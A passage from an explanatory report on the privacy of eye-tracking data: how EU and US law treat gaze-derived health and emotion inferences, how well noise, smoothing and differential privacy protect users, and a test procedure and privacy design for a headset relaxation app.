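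Health data is anything that reveals a person's physical or mental health, and the EU's Court of Justice interprets the special categories of data broadly. In 2022 it ruled that an official's published declaration of interests could contain special category data, because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from the name of their partner. In a 2023 case about Facebook, it ruled that the protection applies even if the information is incorrect or the company did not set out to obtain it. In 2024 it treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data even though customers might have been buying medicine for someone else.

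These rulings undercut the argument that a label is too unreliable to count as health data. The app's schizophrenia flags would very probably all be health data, even though nearly all of them would be wrong.

Stress is harder to classify. A single stress score reveals little about a user's health, but a year of evening scores could suggest an anxiety disorder. Raw gaze recordings are harder still, because someone could run an autism classifier on the gaze of anyone who has watched a film of people talking. If that possibility were enough to make a recording health data, a great many ordinary recordings would qualify. The Court's cases concerned a declaration, online activity and pharmacy orders, so they don't settle how far the rule applies to sensor data. A careful data protection officer would treat eye data as health data as soon as the company plans to infer anything about health from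 it.

Explicit consent requires a clear statement from a user who knows the purpose and is free to refuse. The prompt "to adapt to your mood" mentions neither a stress score nor its storage, so tapping "allow" would not be valid consent to either. The headset's gaze permission doesn't provide that consent, because it covers only access to the eye data. The G7 data protection and privacy authorities' *Smart glasses* (2026), a summary of regulators' positions, warns that consent is questionable when a maker bundles it with general terms or makes it a condition of using the device. Employees can seldom refuse their employer freely, so consent is a weak basis for monitoring at work.

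A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent before a company reads information from a user's device, unless it strictly needs the information for a service the user requested. The G7 data protection and privacy authorities count smart glasses among the devices covered, and the same reasoning should cover headsets. An app that dims a forest scene when the user gets sleepy could probably rely on the exemption, because it needs eyelid data to detect sleepiness. If it also stored stress scores, it would need consent.

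Users can demand a copy of their data and the correction of errors. In practice, according to the G7 data protection and privacy authorities, wearers often see an app's results but rarely get the raw sensor data, so they can't check whether a result is right.

### The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and covers vendors as well as employers and schools. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

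The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, but the AI Act defines that term more broadly than the GDPR does, because the data need not identify anyone. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, list eye tracking among the sources of biometric data. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

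The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* questions the Commission's broad reading of "biometric data". Under an introductory paragraph of the Act, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR, and the ban would then not cover emotion recognition software that can't identify people. The argument for exempting eye tracking would be weaker than for most methods, because eye movements can identify people.

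Whether the ban covers exam software depends on what the software infers. The European Commission considers that the ban allows a university to track where students look during an online exam, for example to detect forbidden notes, because this involves no emotion. If the same software also detects anxiety or arousal, the ban applies. The ban would therefore not cover watching a student's gaze for signs of cheating, as happened at Broward College, but it would cover software that recorded that the student looked sad. The AI Act separately classifies software that monitors gaze for signs of cheating as high-risk.

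It is not always clear whether the ban covers measuring attention. The Commission's examples of banned systems include emotion recognition that a school uses to infer students' interest and attention. But counting the seconds a student looked at the board infers no emotion, and software that detects mind wandering from gaze might or might not be banned. To avoid the ban, a school could record that a student looked away for 40 seconds, but should not let software conclude that the student was bored.

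The Act treats tiredness and pain as physical states, so an employer may use a camera to warn a pilot or driver who is getting drowsy. But the European Commission interprets the Act as banning general monitoring of stress levels at work, even when the employer calls it a health measure, and software that detects burnout or depression among staff.

The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of CE-marked medical devices, whose makers have declared that they meet EU rules. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not property. An employer may measure stress or poor concentration if either would create a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machinery. The employer must check that no less intrusive method would work, and may not use the data to judge performance. The Commission also permits emotion recognition for a worker's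 own training if the results never reach the personnel department and can't affect promotion. A company that trains staff in headsets could rely on this only if it keeps the scores away from managers.

The Commission's guidelines state that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, so the ban on emotion recognition may not cover software that labels a worker schizophrenic, though it covers software that labels the same worker sad. The GDPR would still prohibit most labelling of workers as ill, because the employer would be processing health data and would rarely have a valid exception.

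Data protection regulators had acted against emotion recognition at work before the AI Act. In 2022 Hungary's regulator fined Budapest Bank, which had used software to analyse emotions in recorded calls, and ordered it to stop the analysis. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the regulator treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, so emotion analysis can break the GDPR even when the data belongs to no special category.

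The Future of Privacy Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers mood as well as emotion, and whether it covers software that infers emotions only as a secondary function. The question about mood matters less now, because the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, treat a smartwatch's mood monitor as emotion recognition.

### Emotion recognition everywhere else

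Outside work and education, the AI Act allows emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) give two examples close to the relaxation app. One is the smartwatch, which tells its wearer whether they seem sad, curious or bored. The other is a system that measures players' excitement and frustration from their posture, faces, eye closures and gaze to improve a game. The watch is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the result, so a stress-scoring app would still be high-risk if it processed its data on the device. Like the driver-monitoring system the draft also describes, an app that reacts only to sleepiness would fall outside this class.

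Software that sorts people by illness belongs to another high-risk class, biometric categorisation by sensitive characteristics. The draft's example is a system that infers early signs of disease from how patients walk. A classifier that infers autism or schizophrenia from eye movements does the same thing.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, test its accuracy and allow for human oversight. The Act exempts some systems that have little influence on decisions, but never one that profiles people. The draft guidelines define profiling as evaluating aspects of a person, such as health or behaviour, by automated processing of personal data. A nightly stress score fits that definition, so its developer could not use the exemption.

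None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. This amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, and that date applies to the relaxation app. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

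An eye-tracking test for autism may belong to both groups, because it is a medical device that also categorises patients by their biometric data. Its maker should plan for the earlier date unless the final guidelines rule that out. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. Systems on the market before the deadline are largely exempt from the duties until their makers significantly change the design, so vendors have a reason to launch early.

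Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation have had to inform the people exposed to it, as the European Commission explains. This duty was not postponed for emotion recognition. Mondaq's *AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations* suggests that a game could show a prominent notice before play begins. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* explains that the duty falls on organisations and on individuals acting professionally. A user at home therefore has no duty, but a developer who runs the stress scoring on its own servers probably does. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* points out that giving notice does not make the underlying use lawful.

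Advertisers may use emotion recognition on customers without breaching the workplace ban. But the European Commission says such advertising can fall under the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. Telling an anxious user that a deal is about to expire could breach these bans if it caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. They are much harder to enforce than the workplace ban because such harm has to be proved.

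### Cars

The EU's General Safety Regulation has required a drowsiness warning in all new cars since July 2024 and a distraction warning since July 2026. Carmakers can detect drowsiness without a camera, from how the driver steers, but distraction warnings depend on gaze. The car must warn drivers once they have looked down, for example at a phone, for about three and a half seconds at 50 km/h or more, or about six seconds at lower speeds.

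The same regulation limits how the warning systems that EU law requires may use data. They may not continuously record or keep more than they need for the warning, must delete the data immediately after processing it, and may never make it available to third parties. A carmaker that sold insurers a log of drowsiness warnings from these systems would therefore break this specific rule as well as the GDPR. The rule doesn't clearly cover a second camera that an employer installs, such as the ones that send clips of drivers to fleet managers.

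### Smart glasses and the pending changes to EU law

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, published its *Statement on Smart glasses* in October 2026. The statement is mainly about bystanders whom the wearer films without their knowledge. The common uses it lists, such as photography, calls and translation, do not include tracking the wearer's eyes. However, its starting point is that the GDPR applies whenever glasses process information about an identifiable person, and the wearer is such a person.

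According to the statement, people who use glasses for purely private purposes are exempt from the GDPR, but the makers and app providers who supply the means of processing the data are not. So a company could not defend a mood-reading feature by arguing that wearers were only monitoring themselves at home.

EU institutions are negotiating changes to the GDPR. According to Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, the member states' position would explicitly recognise a company's legitimate interest as a basis for training AI on personal data. It would also drop an unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed, so companies could sometimes continue despite an objection. A headset maker could then more easily train a classifier on gaze recordings without asking users for consent if the recordings are ordinary personal data, but if they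 are health data, it would also need one of the exceptions for special category data.

An early draft of the reform, leaked in November 2025, would have limited that extra protection to data that directly reveals a sensitive trait, which would have excluded many inferred labels. The Commission left this change out of the proposal it published. The proposal would add an exception for biometric authentication that stays under the user's sole control. The regulators support this exception, according to the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting*. It could cover unlocking a headset with an iris scan, but not scoring stress from the same camera.

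### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to doctors, hospitals and insurers, but not to a relaxation app that a consumer downloads. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive users about their data. Beyond that, protection depends on state laws, which differ most in how they define the data they protect.

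| Law | Are eye movements and pupil size covered? | Are inferred mental states covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric law (2008) | No, only scans of the iris, retina or face and a few other identifiers | No |
| Washington health data law (2023) | Yes, if they reveal health or identify the person | Yes, if they concern health |
| Colorado neural data law (2024) | Arguably pupil size, but only if used for identification | Not as neural data |
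| California neural data law (2024) | Arguably pupil size | Not as neural data if inferred from other data |
| Montana neural data law (2025) | No, it excludes pupil dilation by name | No |
| Connecticut neural data law (2025) | No, only measurements of the central nervous system | Not as neural data |
| Federal MIND Act (proposed) | Yes, as "other related data" | Yes, but the bill mainly orders a study |

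Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has the strongest enforcement. Companies need written consent before they collect a covered identifier, and individuals can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Truck drivers have used the law to sue suppliers of cameras that scan their faces. But a list of gaze positions is neither an iris scan nor a scan of face geometry, so the law would not cover the relaxation app if it scored stress from gaze positions alone. It would cover the app if it extracted iris patterns from images of the eye.

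Washington's My Health My Data Act comes closest to covering the inferred label. Its definition of consumer health data includes health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. A depression flag that an app computes from gaze would therefore qualify even if the gaze recording did not. The company must get consent to collect such data, unless it needs the data to provide a service the consumer requested, and must get a separate signed authorisation to sell it. Consumers can sue over violations, but the law does not protect people acting as employees. It is also unclear whether a passing state such as boredom counts as health information.

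Neural data laws fit eye tracking poorly. California and Colorado define neural data as information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system. The nerves that control the pupil are peripheral, so measuring a pupil arguably measures their activity, but a company could argue that a camera measures only a muscle's response. California's law supports the company's argument by excluding information inferred from non-neural data, although the state's general privacy law still treats inferred profiles of a person's psychological traits as personal information. Montana's law explicitly excludes downstream physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation.

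Three Democratic senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission study how to protect neural data and related data, including eye tracking patterns. It would not itself restrict what companies do, but unlike most state laws, it treats eye tracking and brain recordings as part of the same problem.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, takes a similarly wide view. In November 2025, its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that also covers non-neural data from which someone could infer mental states. It calls for protection of mental privacy and for limits on uses such as monitoring employees. The recommendation doesn't bind companies, so an assessor can cite it as a standard but can't enforce it.

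### Should the law regulate the data or what companies do with it?

Suppose one headset estimates stress with electrodes on the scalp, another uses a camera pointed at the pupils, and both store the same score. California would treat the first headset's recordings as neural data but might not treat the second's that way, although the users face the same risk. The law professor Daniel Solove considers this a general flaw in laws that protect listed kinds of sensitive data. Because companies can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, he argues that the law should regulate use, harm and risk instead.

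One response is to widen the list of protected data. Patrick Magee, Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany proposed in 2024 that the law should protect "cognitive biometric data", which includes brain recordings and other bodily or behavioural data that companies process to infer mental states. This would cover data on pupils and saccades. But if the category included eye data whatever its purpose, foveated rendering and drowsiness warnings for drivers would face the same restrictions as secret screening for depression. If it covered eye data only when a company infers mental states, it would work much like a rule on how data is used.

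Rules on use fit the harm more closely but are harder to enforce. A regulator can see that an app requests gaze data, although a stress score computed from that data may exist only on the developer's server. Companies can also rename what they infer, calling interest "engagement", which sounds less like an emotion, or anxiety "wellness", which sounds less like a health matter. The choice of word can matter a lot, as the EU's experience with attention in schools shows.

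Limits on collecting and storing data also work before anyone has decided how to use it. If a company keeps two years of gaze recordings and later buys a better classifier, a ban on certain uses helps only if someone notices the new one. A rule against keeping the recordings would have prevented the inference. Eye data needs both kinds of rule, because limits on collection and storage work best for recordings that companies could reanalyse, while bans on particular inferences work best for employers and schools, which can demand the data openly.

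The table applies these rules to three cases: an employer scores staff for stress during headset training, the relaxation app scores its users every evening, and a clinic tests a child for autism with an eye tracker.

| Question | Workplace | Consumer app | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the GDPR treat the result as health data? | Probably, and employees' consent is rarely valid | Probably, so users must explicitly agree to the score | Yes, with an exception for care by professionals bound to secrecy |
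| Does the AI Act ban the inference? | Yes, outside the narrow medical, safety and training cases | No, but the developer must tell users | No, but the clinic must tell the family |
| When do high-risk duties start? | December 2027, for uses that escape the ban | December 2027 | August 2028, or possibly December 2027 |
| Does Illinois's biometric law apply? | Only to scans such as iris or face geometry | Only to scans such as iris or face geometry | No, it exempts data collected from patients |
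| Does Washington's health data law apply? | No, it excludes employees | Probably, if the score concerns health | Mostly no, because HIPAA applies instead |
| What should the assessor ask for? | Evidence of a specific danger, and a list of who sees the scores | The exact consent wording, and proof that users can refuse | The device's certification, and what its maker does with the recordings |

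## Choosing and testing technical protections

A rule against storing recordings works only if companies follow it. Some technical protections don't depend on that, because a company can't analyse data it never receives. Others change the data before an app gets it, and they need to be tested to find out how much they hide. Researchers have mostly tested whether software can still recognise a person from the changed data, but those tests don't show whether it can still infer that the person is depressed.

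### Withholding the data

The surest protection is not to record the eyes at all, but that disables every feature that relies on eye tracking, such as typing by gaze. It also rules out foveated rendering, which has let headsets draw up to 2.71 times as many frames per second, according to *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* (David-John, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2021).

On-device processing keeps these features. It stops a company from running a new classifier on old recordings, as long as both the recordings and the results stay on the device. This is worth checking. *Exploiting the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data* (Aziz and Komogortsev, 2024) cites an analysis of network traffic from 140 popular virtual reality apps that found 70% of data transmissions inconsistent with the app's privacy policy. A reviewer can record an app's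 network traffic, and can switch off the headset's internet connection to see whether the feature still works. An app that works offline could still upload its results later, so the reviewer should record traffic for several days.

The software on the device can carry personal data if the company trained it on users' recordings. *An investigation of privacy preservation in deep learning-based eye-tracking* (2022) tested this on a neural network that estimates gaze from videos of faces. An attack could often tell whether a video had been in the training data. But on other videos of people in the training data, it was right about only 12 of 21, close to guessing. The network had probably memorised details of the videos rather than people's faces.

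A headset can also analyse gaze data on the device and send apps only events, such as "this button was chosen". Apple's Vision Pro does this for most apps. David-John and colleagues propose a looser version called Gatekeeper. An app specifies a rectangle in the scene and receives data on which fixations fell inside it and how long they lasted, but no stream of gaze positions or pupil sizes. It therefore can't measure how fast the eyes move during a saccade. The researchers did not test how much these events reveal.

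Gaze events could reveal a lot if the app also decides what users see. For example, an app could play a film with people on one side and moving patterns on the other, and request the fixations in each half. It could then run the geometric-preference test for autism, which needs only the share of time a child spends looking at the patterns. An event that reports only which button the user chose doesn't allow this, though an app may still be able to estimate gaze indirectly, as Maynard and colleagues did.

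### Changing the gaze stream

Some apps need a continuous stream of gaze positions. David-John and colleagues tried three ways to make such a stream less revealing. In their clearest test, 18 people each looked at 50 panoramic pictures in a headset for 25 seconds each. Software was trained on people's gaze from three-quarters of the pictures, then tested on recognising each person from the rest. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. The researchers also measured the error in how long each person appeared to look at marked objects.

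| Change to the stream | People recognised | Error in looking time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | None |
| 20 samples a second instead of 60 | 79% | 6 milliseconds |
| Positions rounded to a grid of about 6° | 48% | 247 milliseconds |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 10° | 30% | 36 milliseconds |

Lowering the sampling rate barely helped. Noise helped most, though the software still recognised people five times as often as it would by chance. Noise of 10° disturbed looking times surprisingly little, probably because every sample gets fresh noise. A 250-millisecond fixation contains 15 samples, and their average is off by only about 2.6° in each direction. An app can average the samples too, which undoes much of the protection.

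Software can also adapt to noise. David-John and colleagues used a neural network that predicts where a person will look a tenth of a second later. Its average error rose from 4.3° to 9.5° on noisy data, but fell to 5.4° after they retrained it on noisy data. This helps foveated rendering, but someone who wants to infer a user's mood can retrain a classifier in the same way.

Smoothing replaces each gaze position with an average of recent ones. Aziz and Komogortsev tested it on 38 people who had explored virtual scenes in two sessions, and retrained their recognition software for every combination of protected and unprotected data. Averaging over 1.2 seconds cut the share of people recognised from 62.5% to 10%. They calculated chance as one in 38, or 2.6%. But each round of testing covered only nine or ten people, and if the software chose only among those, 10% was no better than guessing.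 Smoothing also delays the gaze signal. If the newest positions count most, the smoothed gaze runs about 0.4 seconds behind the eye, longer than a typical fixation. That delay could be acceptable for a slow change of scenery, but not for foveated rendering.

Smoothing the gaze data failed to protect people when the software also received the unprotected position of the headset. The software recognised 70% of them, at least as many as with no protection. Headset positions differ between people partly because people differ in height. When the researchers disguised height as well, the rate fell to 33%. These rates varied a lot between rounds, but the drop from smoothing and the rise after adding headset position were both large. A reviewer should therefore ask what other data an app receives alongside protected gaze.

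Vendors may also claim that a special camera makes eye images private. A lensless camera has a patterned mask in place of a lens, and its pictures look like a blur to people. Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026), in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, simulated this kind of camera using eye images from 36 people. Software recognised the person in 96.7% of the blurred pictures and 97.7% of the ordinary ones. With each picture compressed to eight numbers, it still recognised the person in 93.2% of cases.

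Passing on only which of 128 coarse directions the eye was pointing in cut the identification rate to 38.1%, compared with 2.8% by chance, and raised the average gaze error only from 7.1° to 7.4°. However, a developer might log the small difference between the exact direction and the coarse one, and that difference identified people 62.1% of the time. Vimalkanth and Mitra therefore recommend testing every point where data leaves a part of the system.

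Their high figures may not hold after someone takes the headset off and puts it back on. Six simple measures of the picture's position and brightness were enough to recognise 95.5%, so the software may have relied on how the headset sat on each face.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on any one person's data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. Let M be a procedure that computes a result from a dataset and adds random noise, and let S be any set of possible results. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

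Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Replacing one person's data can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The factor is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 3.3 million at ε = 15, which is hardly a limit.

Suppose the relaxation app's developer wants the average fixation length of 1,000 users, and fixation lengths range from 0.11 to 2.75 seconds, as they did in the recordings for *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues, 2019). Replacing one user with another can then change the average by at most 2.64 seconds divided by 1,000, or 2.64 milliseconds. This maximum is called the sensitivity. A standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with its scale set to the sensitivity divided by ε. With ε = 1, the scale is 2.64 milliseconds, and the noise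 is smaller than 1.8 milliseconds half the time. An average of 250 milliseconds might come out as 249 or 252, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

Protecting one user's fixation length in the same way is much harder, because the sensitivity is then the whole 2.64 seconds and the noise would typically be several times larger than the fixation length itself.

Publishing results repeatedly also weakens the protection. Suppose the developer publishes the average of the 1,000 users every half-second for a minute, each time covering the last 30 seconds. Neighbouring results share almost all their data, so the 120 true values are nearly the same while the noise differs each time. Anyone who averages the results shrinks the noise about elevenfold (the square root of 120). Averaging would not uncover the true values if they were unrelated. To keep ε at 1 for the whole minute, the developer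 has to divide it among the 120 results, which raises the scale of the noise to 317 milliseconds, more than the average itself. Publishing one result a minute avoids this.

Raw gaze has the same weakness, because most of a headset's 90 samples a second fall within fixations and are nearly identical. Smoothing can therefore remove added noise, so Steil and colleagues advise against simply adding noise to raw gaze.

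### Experiments with differential privacy

Steil and colleagues added noise to summary features instead. They recorded 20 people reading a comic, a newspaper and a textbook in a headset and computed 52 features, such as the rate of fixations, over 30-second windows. At ε = 15, software could hardly tell men from women, and it matched recordings to the right person 6.4% of the time (chance was 5%). It could still identify the type of document 55% to 70% of the time (chance was 33%).

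The study shows that noise can hide one kind of information while leaving another usable, but the formal guarantee at ε = 15 is very weak. Steil and colleagues don't make clear whether this value applies to each feature or to all 52 together. They also tried to recognise individuals using software trained only on data without added noise, which favours the protection.

In *Differential privacy for eye tracking with temporal correlations*, Bozkir, Günlü and colleagues (2020) addressed the correlation between successive values. They split each recording into chunks and added noise to the differences between successive values, which are much less correlated than the values themselves. They also tried adding noise only to the slowly changing part of the signal. With this second method, software recognised the document type in the same recordings 87% of the time at ε = 0.48 and 88% at ε = 48.

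This result is perhaps too striking, because a hundredfold change in the noise should make more difference. Bozkir and colleagues chose their method's settings separately for each type of document, so the software may have recognised the settings rather than the reading. They accept that this choice leaks some information but consider the leak negligible.

Heat maps, which show where many viewers looked on a picture, can expose one viewer's data even though they combine everyone's. In *Differential Privacy for Eye-Tracking Data*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2019) prove that someone who has the map and every viewer's data but one can subtract to find the missing viewer's. Leaving out some viewers at random doesn't prevent this. Adding noise does, but the map needs a large audience to stay readable. For a map of 300 by 300 points, about 900 viewers allow ε = 1, with a tiny extra chance that the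 guarantee fails. With the same noise and 300 viewers, ε rises to 3, a weaker guarantee. In a simulated map with noise added, the places that attracted the most attention stayed clearly visible.

Live gaze can also be protected with a formal guarantee. David-John and colleagues mention a method by Li and colleagues that cut recognition to chance on one dataset, and Bozkir and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that people still enjoyed the virtual experience.

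The company that adds the noise usually has to hold the unprotected recordings, so users must trust it. Even with differential privacy, a developer can use data from 1,000 protected volunteers to learn how depressed people's eyes tend to move, then apply that to a user's unprotected recording. The noise also reduces accuracy, especially for groups that are rare in the data, as noted in the 2022 study of the gaze network.

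There is no agreed value for ε. *Gaze3P* (Elfares, Reisert and colleagues, 2026) provides recordings of 100 people looking at 1,000 stimuli, partly to help set the strength of protections according to what each person considers private. A device that estimated what a user considers private from their gaze would be making another sensitive inference, so it should not send the result anywhere.

### Do these protections hide emotions or disorders?

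All the experiments on altered gaze data tested whether software could recognise people, and two also tested whether it could guess their gender. None tested whether software could still detect an emotion or a disorder. Hiding identity does not guarantee protection against these inferences, since the developer of an app with user accounts already knows whose eyes it is recording.

Some studies of classifiers provide indirect evidence about which protections work. Lowering the sampling rate looks like a poor defence against stress detection, because Laut and colleagues' software performed almost as well at lower rates. Adding noise looks better, although Shi and colleagues' software still recognised emotions well above chance after they added a lot of it. Hiding what was on the display may not help much, judging by Liaqat and colleagues' autism software.

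A protection that prevents recognition can still allow diagnosis, as autism tests show. David-John and colleagues' noise changed looking times by only 36 milliseconds, which they count as a success. But many autism tests measure how long a child looks at people, so they would probably still work on data with this kind of noise. Adding noise to gaze positions also leaves pupil size unchanged, so the headset would have to alter that separately.

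### How to test a protection

A developer or an independent laboratory can fill this gap for a particular product in five steps:

1. Write down the unwanted inference, who could make it and from what data. "The developer labels users as stressed from a month of evening sessions" is specific enough to test.
2. Record people in the conditions in which they will use the product, and label the recordings with evidence that doesn't depend on the task, such as questionnaires and cortisol for stress.
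3. Train a classifier on the unprotected data and measure its AUC on new people. If the AUC is already close to 0.5, this test can't show that the protection works.
4. Protect all the recordings, train the classifier again from the start on the protected data, and measure the AUC on new people. Include everything the recipient would have, such as head movements and the scene on the display.
5. Run the intended feature on the same protected data and measure how much worse it gets.

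A classifier trained on clean data may fail on noisy data only because the two differ, so testers should retrain it on noisy data. In Steil and colleagues' study, a classifier trained on clean data could no longer guess gender at ε = 30, but one trained on noisy data could do so until the noise was increased to ε = 15. A tester who skipped the retraining would have approved too little noise. Testers should also try several types of classifier, since one may succeed where another fails.

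The number of people tested also matters, because even if the protection works perfectly, the measured AUC will differ from 0.5 by chance. It will usually fall within 0.18 of 0.5 with 20 people in each group, within 0.08 with 100, and within 0.04 with 400. A vendor's report of "no better than guessing" from a test of 20 people is therefore very weak evidence that the protection works.

The test should also cover as many sessions as the recipient would collect. Take the earlier invented example of evening scores, and suppose that a protection adds fresh noise to every evening's score, with twice the standard deviation of the normal variation between evenings:

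| Evenings combined | AUC without noise | AUC with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 365 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Noise added to each evening's data looks effective after one evening but gives almost no protection after a year. Deleting each evening's data would protect users better.

### A design for the relaxation app

The relaxation app has one feature worth keeping, which dims the forest when the user gets sleepy. The main inference to prevent is that the user is stressed or depressed, recorded as a label on their account. The app should therefore request eyelid data but not gaze, pupil size or images of the eye.

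It can also work with few samples. At ten samples a second, a drowsy closure of 0.7 seconds appears in about seven samples and an ordinary blink of a tenth of a second in about one. The app can hold the last minute in memory, compare the share of closed-eye time with a threshold, dim the forest and overwrite the data. It should not log when it dimmed the scene or how bright the scene was, because anyone with the log could tell when the user gets tired.

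On some headsets, the permission for eyelid data also covers other facial expressions, so the app would receive more than it needs. A headset maker could fix this by offering an "eyelids drooping" event. Until then, a reviewer should confirm that the app ignores the other expressions and check its network traffic for eye data. For the fifth step of the test, the developer can have volunteers use the app late in the evening, then compare how often the forest dims when they are sleepy in this version and in one that uses everything the headset records.

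The developer may also want to know how many people the feature reaches. Each headset can report whether the forest dimmed that week, sending the true answer with a probability of 73% and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then 2.7 times as likely from a user whose forest dimmed as from one whose forest didn't, which is differential privacy with ε = 1. The headset adds the noise, so the user doesn't have to trust the developer with the true answer. With reports from 100,000 users, the developer can correct for the false answers and estimate the share of users whose forest dimmed to within about 0.7 percentage points. Each headset should send only one report. If it sent one every week, a user who is always sleepy would produce about three times as many yeses as noes, and the developer could soon work out the truth.

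The developer should remove the stress score. No published test shows that smoothing or adding noise to the eye data needed for the score would stop the developer from inferring more than the score, and the score itself is the sensitive part. If the developer still offers it, the headset should compute it only for users who ask, show it to nobody else and delete it when the session ends. The prompt should say "estimate your stress" instead of "adapt to your mood". The developer should repeat the whole test before releasing any update that requests a new kind of eye data.
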